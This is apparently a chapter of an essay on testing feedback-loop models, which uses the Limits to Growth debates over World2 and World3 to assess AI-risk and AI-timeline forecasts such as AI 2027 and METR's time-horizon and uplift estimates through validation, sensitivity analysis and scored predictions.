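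He explained the objections more fully in an interview for *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974). He said World2 assumes that population grows faster as people get richer, though almost every study had found the opposite. It also has no technological progress, although output per unit of input had risen by 1.5 to 3 percent a year for a century. Even at 1.5 percent a year, that ratio would rise about sevenfold over 130 years. World2 has no prices and no political system, so its people don't adapt and behave, in Nordhaus's phrase, like "dumb lemmings." In a real economy, when ore becomes scarce, its price rises, and firms recycle, economize or switch to something else.

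### What Forrester's reply answers

Forrester, Low and Mass replied in *The debate on World dynamics* (*Policy Sciences*, 1974). Their best argument is about population. World2 starts with a birth rate of 4 percent and a death rate of 2.8 percent a year, and multiplies each by factors that are all about 1 under 1970 conditions. If the standard of living doubles and nothing else changes, the birth rate falls to 3.4 percent and the death rate to just under 2 percent. Population growth therefore rises from 1.2 to 1.4 percent a year, even though people are having fewer children.

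Nordhaus had compared this single relationship with figures from real countries, where food, crowding and pollution also differ. Forrester and his co-authors objected that he had not accounted for those other influences. Ugo Bardi, a physical chemist who defends the world models, reports in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018) that they then ran the whole model, and that its birth rates changed with income roughly as historical birth rates had.

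The reply shows that Nordhaus's comparison was unfair, but not that World2 explains population correctly. In World2, better-fed people have more children, so a country's population should grow faster as it becomes richer and better fed, unless crowding or pollution slows it. Demographers usually explain small families in rich countries by education, contraception and lower child mortality. World2 includes none of these factors, so the model as a whole can produce the correct population curve even if its assumptions about births are wrong.

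Nordhaus also complained that, in the model, doubling both the blast furnaces and the ore fields would quadruple the output of iron. Bardi answers that Nordhaus was again looking at one equation and ignoring the others. This defense is weaker here, because the other equations change the stocks only in later years and so can't correct output in the year of the doubling.

Running World2 again cannot show whether prices and technology would prevent the decline, because the model contains neither. Someone would have to add them, with evidence of how strongly firms respond to scarcity.

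Bardi disputes the charge that Forrester ignored data. He says Forrester used historical figures to set World2's numbers and left them out of his graphs for clarity. But a model with 22 hand-drawn curves can fit a smooth rise in population in many ways, so the fit is weak evidence for any one curve. Economists also rely on weakly supported assumptions. Keen points out that Nordhaus's own 1991 work on climate change classed 87 percent of the American economy, including mining, as barely affected by warming, largely because the work happens indoors.

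The charge applies much less to World3. The team's technical book, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World* (1974), explains the equations and the evidence for them at length. A critical group at the University of Sussex examined that evidence and judged some of it insufficient, but according to Bardi they never said there was none. Donella Meadows, one of World3's builders, later wrote in *Groping in the Dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982) that some of the model's numbers were well-known physical constants, some came from social statistics that would probably change, and some were "pure guesses." She also doubted parts of the model's structure, such as the assumption that a given amount of capital always produces the same output.

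Documentation for the 1992 update was poorer. The published book did not describe the equations, so Nordhaus had to work out the changes from a computer program the team gave him.

### Fifty years of data

Here are the dates from the 1972 standard run, the dates Nordhaus reports for the 1992 update, and the actual figures, which come from the United Nations and its Food and Agriculture Organization.

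| | 1972 standard run | 1992 baseline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 6 billion in 2000, peak of 7 billion in 2030 | Peak around 2035 | 6.2 billion in 2000, 7 billion in 2011, 8 billion in 2022 |
| Food per person | Peak in 2015 | Peak in 1994, then a 40% fall over three decades | Higher in 2022 than in 1994 or 2015 |
| Industrial output per person | Peak in 2015 | Peak around 2010 | Higher in 2023 than in 2015 |
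| Lasting pollution | Peak in 2035, at 11 times the 1970 level | Not reported | No agreed measure |

The population projection for 2000, made 28 years earlier, was only about 3 percent too low. But in 1958 the United Nations had already projected 6.3 billion for 2000 without modeling resources or pollution. A forecast shows the value of modeling a feedback only if it beats forecasts that leave the feedback out, and this one did not clearly do so.

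World3 did worse where its feedbacks should have mattered. Its standard run has population peaking at seven billion in 2030, but the world passed seven billion in 2011 and kept growing. The United Nations now expects about 8.6 billion people in 2030 and a peak of roughly 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If the 2030 projection is right, the standard run will be about 18 percent too low for that year. Food and industrial output per person have not started to fall on either schedule.

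World3's pollution variable is hard to check against data because it combines everything from short-lived gases to radioactive waste in one number. People who make the comparison often use carbon dioxide instead. Its concentration in the air rose from about 325 parts per million in 1970 to 425 in 2024, an increase of 31 percent. The amount above the pre-industrial level of 280 more than tripled. World3's definition of pollution doesn't settle which of these measures is right, so whoever makes the comparison has to choose, usually after seeing the data.

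Lane (2019) argues in *New truths begin as heresies* that World2 and World3 "did not forecast" and were meant to give insight into policy. That describes their purpose fairly, and missing a date by ten years doesn't refute the idea that growth must eventually meet a limit. But if the runs were not forecasts, their agreement with later data can't count in their favor either.

Several researchers have looked for such agreement. In 2008 Graham Turner compared three of World3's scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, made a newer comparison for a Harvard thesis, which she published as a journal article in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington. She used four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model:

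- the standard run
- the same run with twice the resources
- a world with rapid technological progress
- a world that deliberately stops growing.

The best matches were the run with twice the resources, which collapses from pollution, and the run with rapid progress, which declines without collapsing. The standard run, which Turner had favored, was no longer among the closest. Herrington also found that the differences in fit were often small and that the scenarios diverge much more after 2020.

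Nebel and colleagues (2023) adjusted the model's numbers instead, searching for values that made it match the data more closely. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, though most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. World3 can therefore be made to fit recent history and still collapse. The recalibration doesn't test the equations that cause the collapse, because the researchers kept them.

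### Why a match during growth says little about collapse

The table for $f$ shows why. World3's standard run assumes a stock of resources that would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by 4 percent a year from 1970, and we ignore earlier use, 40 percent of the stock is gone after 40 years, in about 2010, but $f$ is still only 5 percent. Twelve years later, in about 2022, 70 percent is gone and $f$ has risen to 50 percent.

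A rival model could keep $f$ at 5 percent forever, on the assumption that miners keep finding better methods. The two models make identical predictions until 2010. An analyst who found in 2010 that World3 had matched four decades of data would have had equally good evidence for the rival, in which industry never collapses for lack of resources. The most informative data would be direct measurements of $f$, the share of industry's capital that goes into mining and drilling. If that share stayed flat while deposits ran down, it would be evidence against World3 long before the two models' total output differed.

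Modelers with access to much the same history have reached opposite conclusions. According to *Understanding World Models*, computer models of the world have produced results ranging from mass starvation to universal prosperity for two or three times as many people.

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is similarly weak evidence. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year in one model and 10 percent in another. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is $e^{-0.03}$, or 97 percent, in the first model and $e^{-0.3}$, or 74 percent, in the second. Three such years favor the model with the lower hazard by only 1.3 to 1. If the models differ only about the danger from AI systems that nobody has built yet, those years don't favor either of them.

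### Tests that do not need a disaster

System dynamics modelers have developed ways to check their models without waiting for the outcome. Forrester and Peter Senge published a list of 17 tests in 1980. Zagonel and Corbet report in *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* that a leading figure in the field worried the list was so daunting that many modelers might use none of it. They also describe an attempt to rate the tests by their benefits and the resources they require. By these partly subjective ratings, checking a model's structure, units and boundary gave more benefit for the resources used than the more popular sensitivity analysis.

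*Model validation in System Dynamics* (Barlas, 1994) puts the tests in order, and Barlas used the same order in a well-known 1996 article. A modeler first compares each equation with what people know about the real system, then runs the model under unusual conditions to expose faults in its structure. Checking how well the output matches the past is worthwhile only after these two steps. In this approach, an equation that contradicts known cause and effect refutes the model even if the output fits. By that standard, Nordhaus was right to examine World2's equations separately, though he also needed to hold the other influences fixed.

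Barlas adds that standard statistical tests are practically useless for a single boom and bust. A modeler can at best compare features such as the height and timing of the peak, and for AI catastrophe there is no past peak to compare.

### Running the tests on an AI risk model

Checking a model's structure means asking whether each equation describes how the cause works in the world. This is possible now for many parts of an AI risk model. In Gan's model, for example, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the computing power it gets. A lab could check this by comparing similar projects with different computing budgets. It could also check whether safety researchers learn as much from studying deployed models as Gan assumes. But nobody can yet check the equations for how hazard rises with capability, since they describe catastrophes from systems that don't exist.

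Part of this test is to check that a model accounts for where its resources come from. *Earth4All model review* (2024) criticizes a recent successor to World3 for not tracking mass or energy, and therefore assuming a large supply of renewable energy without limiting the metals needed to build it. In his response, Earth4All (2024), the model's defender attributes the criticism to a long-running dispute about what models are for. Even so, an AI modeler can easily make the same mistake with chips. In the five-year example, racing raises capability in year 5 from 16 to 39. If capability is proportional to the number of chips, the racing labs need 2.4 times as many, but the example doesn't include a source for them.

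Modelers can also run the units test now, with little effort. Gan's hazard equation passes because state hazard and step hazard are both monthly rates and safety knowledge is a pure number, as an exponent must be. Barlas warns that a model should pass without invented scaling factors that have no real meaning.

Testing a model under extreme conditions often reveals more. The two equations for capability and restraint from the previous section, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.75$ a year, gave sensible results when capability started at 1 and restraint at 0. If restraint starts at 3 instead, capability falls to $-3$, which is meaningless. The equations work only while capability is ahead of restraint, so they are unsuitable for studying a world whose rules are already stricter than its technology requires.

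Gan's equations have a less obvious problem. Capability research speeds up with the amount of computing power, but safety learning depends only on the *share* of computing power that a lab gives it. If that share stayed the same, a lab with a thousand times as many chips would develop capabilities about 32 times as fast but learn about safety no faster. With a thousandth of its chips, its capability research would almost stop while its safety learning continued at the same rate. Neither result is plausible. This might not matter if computing power stayed roughly constant, but under Gan's slowest common rule it grows about 2,900-fold before the takeoff period ends. The model may therefore understate how much safety researchers could learn during a long slowdown. Gan's separate run with a tripling yield allows for only part of this.

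The boundary test checks whether a model leaves out a response that would change its conclusion. World2 left out prices, and the AI models described so far leave out most of what customers, insurers and investors would do if AI systems began to cause large losses. For example, a company whose AI agents had just destroyed a client's records might lose business before any government acted. A modeler can already test this by adding a crude version of the missing loop, in which each serious incident lowers the revenue that pays for new chips, and checking whether the ranking of policies changes. The test can only cover omissions that somebody has thought of.

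A model's variables also need clear definitions. The 1992 sequel to *The Limits to Growth* proposed limiting industrial output to $350 per person, which it said was about South Korea's level. The economist William Nordhaus put South Korea's income per person at $7,190. Dennis Meadows explained that the $350 meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Even with that definition, Nordhaus calculated, the limit would leave incomes at about a tenth of the level in rich countries. After twenty years of work on the model, its builders and Nordhaus could not agree on what one of its main quantities measured. In models of AI risk, "capability" is at least as likely to cause this kind of confusion.

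Past behavior can test only part of an AI risk model. Modelers have records of computing power, test scores, AI model releases, company spending and public opinion. They can fit the risk model to data up to the end of 2025 and check its output for 2026, much as Rahmandad and colleagues tested their COVID-19 model on later data. They should also check that the model computes the results it claims to reproduce. *Earth4All model review* criticizes the Earth4All model for forcing some variables to set values in particular years. Similarly, if an AI risk model takes the growth of computing power as an input, matching that growth is not evidence that the model is right.

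The parts that determine the probability of catastrophe have no such record. Nobody can test how the hazard depends on capability, whether safety methods still work on systems much stronger than today's, or how governments would act in the last months before a disaster.

### Predictions that could be scored

An AI modeler can still publish predictions about the links that lead to a catastrophe. The useful predictions are those that differ between versions of the model. Population in 2000 was a poor test of World3 because forecasters who didn't use its feedbacks expected nearly the same number as World3 projected.

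The speed of regulation is a better candidate. The section before last compared two assumptions about how long binding rules would take to follow the surge of public concern in September 2026. One was two years on average, and the other was five months. Ten weeks without a rule hardly distinguished them, but a full year would. The slow assumption gives a 39 percent chance of a binding rule by September 2027, and the fast one gives 91 percent. If there is no rule by then, the evidence will favor the slow assumption by nearly 7 to 1.

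A simple way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better:

| By September 2027 | Slow version (39%) | Fast version (91%) |
|---|---|---|
| A binding rule exists | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| No binding rule exists | 0.15 | 0.83 |

The score is meaningful only if the modeler writes down beforehand what counts as a binding rule, including whether a state law or an export order that lasts three weeks would qualify. Otherwise, people can easily choose a convenient measure afterward, as World3's pollution index shows.

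Other links also offer predictions:

| Link | If the feedback is strong | If it is weak or absent | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | A lab tests models for less time after a rival's launch | No change | Dates of training, testing and release |
| Public concern | Concern falls by half within six months of a surge | It lasts, and later surges add to it | The same survey question every month |
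| Response to incidents | A lab moves computing power into safety work after a serious incident | The share stays the same | Audited company records |
| Lasting safety knowledge | A method still works on the next generation of models | It loses much of its effect | The same tests on successive models |

For the racing prediction, suppose five labs each release four models a year, and each release has a similar earlier one to compare it with. If rivals' launches made no difference, testing time would be as likely to rise as to fall, and 15 or more decreases out of 20 would happen only about 2 percent of the time. The evidence would be weaker in practice, because labs might all shorten their tests for a common reason, such as better testing software. Comparing releases that followed a rival's launch with releases that didn't would help rule that out.

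Each prediction also needs a simple baseline, such as "next year will be like this year." If the feedback model can't predict the speed of rulemaking or the length of safety tests better than that baseline, there is little reason to trust what it adds to a forecast of catastrophe.

Even a model that wins all of these comparisons contains one number they can't check, the fraction of serious AI incidents that become catastrophes. A modeler might assume it is one in a thousand. Auditors can count the incidents and check how well the model predicted them. But a few hundred incidents would probably pass without a catastrophe whether the true figure was one in a thousand or one in a million, and the probability of catastrophe would be about a thousand times higher in the first case.

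## Testing how far the result depends on the assumptions

Even when an AI risk model passes every available check on its structure, one guessed number can determine its result. Modelers use sensitivity analysis to find such numbers, and equations that have the same effect. They usually start with the test that takes the least work and end with the one that takes the most.

| Test | What it shows | What a modeler can still miss |
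|---|---|---|
| Change one number | Which inputs matter most near their starting values | Effects that need several changes at once |
| Change several together | Combinations that reverse the result | How likely those combinations are |
| Draw every number at random, many times | How widely the results spread, and which kinds are common | Inputs that move together, and ranges that are too narrow |
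| Change the equations | Whether the result comes from the way the model is built | Causes that no version includes |

A modeler who only changes one number at a time can be badly misled, because the effect of one assumption can depend on another. In the five-year example, a year's delay in regulation added more than twice as much risk when the labs were racing as when they were not.

### Three 10 percent changes to World3

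In World3's standard run, the world's population collapses during this century. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) describes how Vermeulen and de Jongh challenged that result in 1976. They changed each of the model's numbers by a small percentage to find the most influential ones, then changed several of those together. Changing three of them by 10 percent each in 1975 was enough to avert the collapse.

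One of their combinations raised the amount of capital needed for each unit of industrial output, raised the share of output that people consume, and shortened the life of capital. The equation for industrial output in the previous section shows why such small changes matter. While resources are plentiful, and if people consume 43 percent of output and industry reinvests 35 percent, capital grows at these rates:

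| Change | Growth of industrial capital per year | Years for capital to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 18 |
| 10% more capital per unit of output | 2.9% | 24 |
| 10% more consumption, at the expense of reinvestment | 2.6% | 27 |
| 10% shorter life of capital | 3.1% | 22 |
| All three | 0.9% | 77 |

Growth is the small difference between new investment and wear, so a modest change in either has a large effect on growth. Three changes in the same direction nearly stop it, and industry then uses up its resources much more slowly. A feedback-loop model of AI in which regulation only just holds back capability would be fragile for the same reason.

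People can influence how much they consume and how long machinery lasts, so if World3's equations were right, this sensitivity would mean that modest policies could prevent a disaster. Critics instead took the sensitivity as a reason to dismiss the model. Heath and colleagues quote a 1977 paper by Austin and Cottler, which argued that the output of such a sensitive model is of "little practical interest."

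### A million runs of World3

Heath and colleagues used Monte Carlo analysis, running World3 a million times with inputs drawn at random for each run. Where they could, they based the spread of each input on the data behind it. Where data were sparse, they assigned a spread of 5 to 20 percent of the input's value, with the widest spreads for inputs that came from intuition or a single source.

The results varied widely. The standard deviation of population peaked at about 1.5 billion people, or 0.43 times the 1970 population. For 2030, the middle 90 percent of runs spanned 3.76 billion people. Yet more than 95 percent of the runs had nearly the same shape, with growth followed by decline.

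This is consistent with Vermeulen and de Jongh's result, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose each of their three numbers has a standard deviation of 10 percent, and the collapse is averted only if all three are off by at least 10 percent in the helpful direction. Each has a 16 percent chance of that, so the chance for all three is $0.16^3$, or 0.4 percent. About 4,000 runs in a million would escape the collapse, far too few to change the general pattern. Two of the 100 population curves that Heath and colleagues plotted rose slowly for the whole period.

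Vermeulen and de Jongh showed that an escape exists, while Heath and colleagues estimated how often errors in the inputs would produce one by accident. A government making all three changes would choose them deliberately, so the rarity of the escape under random errors is not evidence of whether a policy could achieve it.

Heath and colleagues also assumed that the inputs vary independently. In the example, if the three numbers always moved together, the chance of escape would be 16 percent instead of 0.4 percent. Some of World3's inputs probably are linked, since badly made machinery both produces less and wears out sooner. The result also depends on the spreads assigned to the inputs, which Heath and colleagues call "essentially arbitrary" in their own study. In the example, a standard deviation of 20 percent would raise the chance of escape to about 3 percent even if the numbers were independent.

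More seriously, every run used the same equations. World3 has no separate stock of renewable resources, and Heath and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly guarantees a collapse. They also kept each run's inputs fixed throughout, so the modeled society never changes course as conditions worsen. They suggest adding a policy that begins in a randomly chosen year. The million runs show only that, under World3's equations, a society that never responds would probably decline, whatever the exact inputs.

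### When AI research becomes explosive

AI forecasters have done most of their sensitivity testing on one reinforcing loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. The loop's effect depends on how much better AI increases research output and how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

Let $S$ be the efficiency of AI software. Suppose that doubling $S$ multiplies research effort by $2^{\varphi}$ and makes each further percentage gain $2^{\beta}$ times as hard. If $g$ is the growth rate when $S = 1$, then

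$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = g\,S^{\varphi-\beta}.$$

Growth is exponential when $\varphi$ equals $\beta$ and slows down when $\varphi$ is smaller. When $\varphi$ is larger, growth keeps accelerating, and $S$ reaches infinity after a time of $1/[g(\varphi-\beta)]$. If $g$ is 1 per year, that takes 5 years when $\varphi$ exceeds $\beta$ by 0.2, and 10 years when it exceeds it by 0.1. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some limit missing from the equation must take over by then.

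*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for explosive growth in an economy with many research sectors. In the model, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere produces infinite growth within six years. This result holds even if some tasks resist automation, as long as AI takes over other tasks fast enough.

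A small error in the estimated strength of the feedback can change the kind of future a model predicts, as well as the date. Modelers should therefore report how far their inputs are from the point where the feedback and diminishing returns balance.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 curve

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI automates its own development during 2027. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. One model behind the scenario extended METR's time-horizon trend until AI became a "superhuman coder," able to match a lab's best programmers while working much faster and in many copies.

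The forecast date depended heavily on the assumed growth curve for the time horizon. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that, with median inputs, the old model forecast a superhuman coder in September 2028 if each doubling of the time horizon took equally long, and in January 2027 if doublings became faster.

In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a detailed critique of the model. Titotal argued that the accelerating curve had little evidence behind it and fitted METR's earlier data poorly, and that the forecast hardly changed when the starting time horizon was absurdly low. A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the next doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take $5/0.1 = 50$ months. Here is the time needed to reach tasks that take a person a working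 year of 2,000 hours:

| Starting time horizon | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 65 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 114 months | 45 months |

The accelerating curve implies that an AI that can handle only one-second tasks is just 8 months behind one that can handle 15-minute tasks. That is hard to believe, so titotal's objection is serious.

The test is also flawed because it changes the starting horizon but keeps the next doubling at 5 months. If doublings get faster as the horizon grows, they should be slower for a weaker AI. On the same curve, the doubling that begins at one second takes 14 months, and growth from one second to the target horizon takes 128 months. The starting point therefore matters a great deal when a modeler changes both numbers together. But changing both leaves the curve open to titotal's other objection, because the curve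 then makes a definite prediction about how slowly the horizon grew in the past.

Eli Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo. They accepted that titotal had found some mistakes, and they paid a $500 bounty, but they denied that the critique overturned their conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also kept the accelerating curve. They argued, as the AI Futures Project did again in December, that some AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the measured horizon must at some point rise rapidly toward infinity. This is a reasonable argument that growth accelerates eventually, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts or that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

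### Five years later, then earlier again

The December 2025 model moved the date of full coding automation back by three to five years. With median inputs it gave December 2031 for the superhuman coder, about five years after the old model's result with the accelerating curve. The AI Futures Project explains where the five years came from:

- About two years came from a smaller speed-up of research before full automation. The old model had left out diminishing returns, and a bug had also exaggerated the help from early AI systems.
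- About one year came from including the computing power that experiments need.
- About one year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from new values for other inputs, mostly those that govern the time horizon.

Roughly three of the five years therefore came from the way the model was built. Random sampling with the old equations could not have revealed that they left out diminishing returns. Lifland had used his judgment to allow for such errors. His median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030 when the old model gave December 2028, and in December he again forecast a later date than the model did.

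In the new model, feedback and diminishing returns nearly balance. The AI Futures Project examined what would happen after full automation if progress came only from better "research taste," the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the median case, each doubling of research speed took 20 percent longer than the last, but in 38 percent of the simulations, doublings became faster. The same model can therefore produce either runaway acceleration or an acceleration that dies out until more computing power arrives.

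It also has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), by Thomas Kwa, warns that one of them, which controls whether the doublings of the time horizon speed up, could move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and does not use the time horizon. Its main equation is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta},$$

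where $L$ is human labor, $C$ is computing power and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. When $f$ is one half, people concentrate on the other half of the tasks, and each of those gets twice as much labor. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much labor and computing power contribute.

In the median run, AI automates 99 percent of AI research in 2032. Kwa varied each parameter in turn and found that two had far more influence than the rest:

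- **Diminishing returns, $\beta$.** Kwa's range is 0.3 to 1. After software becomes a thousand times as efficient, the same research produces percentage gains 8 times as slowly if $\beta$ is 0.3, and 1,000 times as slowly if it is 1.
- **The slowness of automation, $1/v$.** Kwa's range is 1.5 to 4.2. Going from 50 to 99 percent automation takes about a 1,000-fold increase in software efficiency times computing power at the low end, and a 240-million-fold increase at the high end. At the growth rates Kwa assumes for early 2026, that is the difference between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

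Even so, a $\beta$ of 0.9 alone delays the median only to 2034, and Kwa finds that both parameters would have to be high to push it past 2036. This robustness result is useful, but the ranges are educated guesses, Kwa drew the basic inputs independently of one another, and the model took about 15 hours to build and write up. It also can't be tested properly on the past, because AI did little AI research before 2025.

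Forecasts then moved the other way:

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, *AI 2027* model | Superhuman coder | January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the curve |
| December 2025, new model | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo | A lab would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Mid-2028, changed from late 2029 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | AI makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Even odds before 2029 |
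| November 2026, Lifland and five co-authors | AI makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Probably 2027 |

The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The last change is larger than the dates suggest, because the milestones differ and making researchers unnecessary is harder than replacing programmers. These swings fit within the uncertainty Lifland had stated, and his range held up much better than anyone's median. In December 2025 he gave a 10 percent chance of full coding automation by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would come after 2085.

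### What the November measurements changed

The November forecast followed new evidence about the feedback. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches $2^{0.8}$. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's range.

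Lifland and colleagues' own model had made this look unlikely in August, when even the version with Kokotajlo's aggressive inputs gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. They responded by keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. The median date for AI to make human researchers unnecessary then became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

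Filtering runs this way makes sense if the model's structure is right and only its inputs were wrong. If the model lacks an important cause, the filter selects runs whose extreme inputs happen to produce the same effect. Lifland and colleagues looked for why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, so the result depends on how many past measurements the runs have to match.

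The cause of the acceleration is uncertain too. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence that AI was responsible. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The LessWrong user dprkay replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits them well. Another user, gw, suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that a similar acceleration at OpenAI came from two years of ordinary human research, which produced its gains all at once when the company fixed its problems with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

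These are only forum comments, but their distinction between a stored-up burst of progress, which ends, and a feedback loop, which compounds, matters more than any parameter. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

METR's other November measurement looks more stable. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and reached up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. That is much closer to Cotra's January forecast than to her March one, although the new tasks make the comparison rough.

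*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. As with World3, the trend is less sensitive to the assumptions than the specific values are. The trend could still change if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

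For forecasting, the larger problem is deciding what horizon AI needs to automate coding. Kokotajlo has asked whether it is one month or 100 years. At METR's doubling time, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month in about 9 months and to 100 working years in about 46 months. An error by a factor of 2.3 in today's horizon would shift either date by only about 4 months. Measuring today's horizon more precisely would therefore reduce uncertainty about the date only slightly.

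The time humans need for a task may also be an uneven measure of AI ability, so a curve that looks steady in human time may not reflect steady growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

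*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real work tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 times the estimate from OpenAI's data and 41 times the estimate from Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by about a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that progress on real work is also slower.

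AI also does worse when a task requires judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research and found none of the designs good enough to use, though the newest models came closer than those of a year ago. Forecasts of fully automated research assume that AI will acquire this kind of judgment.

### Which numbers reverse the result

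Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, include a model small enough to test by hand. It uses "coding uplift," the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers. If today's uplift is $u_0$, full automation corresponds to an uplift of $u^*$, and the excess over 1 doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

$$D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}\right).$$

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at full automation. Here is what happens when one of them changes:

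| Change | Months from August 2026 | Date of full coding automation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Full automation needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The values come from the forecasters' own sources. An experiment by METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because programmers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's employees gave an uplift of 4, which may well be an overestimate. The choice between the experiment and the survey moves the date by 31 months, far more than the other changes in the table.

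With the other inputs at Kokotajlo's medians, coding automation arrives before 2030 in the model unless today's uplift is below about 1.07 or the doubling time is above 9.5 months. It arrives before 2028 only if uplift is already above 2.9 or the doubling time is below 3.9 months. The forecast of automation before 2030 therefore holds across most of the plausible range, although the range from METR's experiment includes 1.07. Whether automation arrives before 2028 depends on which evidence about uplift the forecaster believes. METR's November estimate supports the higher values, because making a lab's overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires making its staff much more than 1.7 times as productive.

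Lifland and colleagues also anchored their full model in three ways, using time horizons, uplift and company revenue, and were encouraged that the resulting dates were similar. This similarity is weaker support than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three versions and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their views. The three versions also use the same equations for how automation speeds up research.

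Every one of these dates assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Regulation and racing could change the dates, so a modeler shouldn't use them as a fixed schedule for capability. The modeler should instead put the uplift trend inside the risk model, where regulation and racing can alter it, and then repeat the tests on the quantity that matters for the decision. If a licensing law lowers the risk of catastrophe at an uplift of both 1.2 and 4, the modeler can recommend it without knowing the date. If the law helps only when automation is at least two years away, the modeler should report that condition.

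A controlled experiment on uplift inside the leading labs, repeated about every six months, would narrow the range more than any other measurement. If it showed that today's uplift was between 1.5 and 2.5, the range of dates from that input would shrink from 31 months to 8. It would also help explain the acceleration of 2026. If AI is driving the acceleration, uplift should keep rising along with the labs' progress, whereas progress could have jumped with little change in uplift if the labs were releasing stored-up human research.

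## Stating results without claiming too much

A feedback model gives conditional results. They describe what would happen if its equations were right and people behaved as the modeler assumed. Even if the equations are right, an unconditional forecast needs two more numbers, the probability $p$ that people will behave that way and the chance of disaster if they don't:

$$P(\text{disaster}) = p \times P(\text{disaster, if they do}) + (1-p) \times P(\text{disaster, if they don't}).$$

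Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance of an AI catastrophe if governments never regulate AI. The forecaster estimates a 30 percent chance that they never will, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if they do. The unconditional forecast is $0.3 \times 60 + 0.7 \times 10 = 25$ percent. Anyone who reports the model's result as "a 60 percent chance of catastrophe" has assumed, probably without noticing, that governments will never regulate AI.

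People rarely make this step openly. They repeat the result and leave out the "if," as many did with *The Limits to Growth*.

### What *The Limits to Growth* was for

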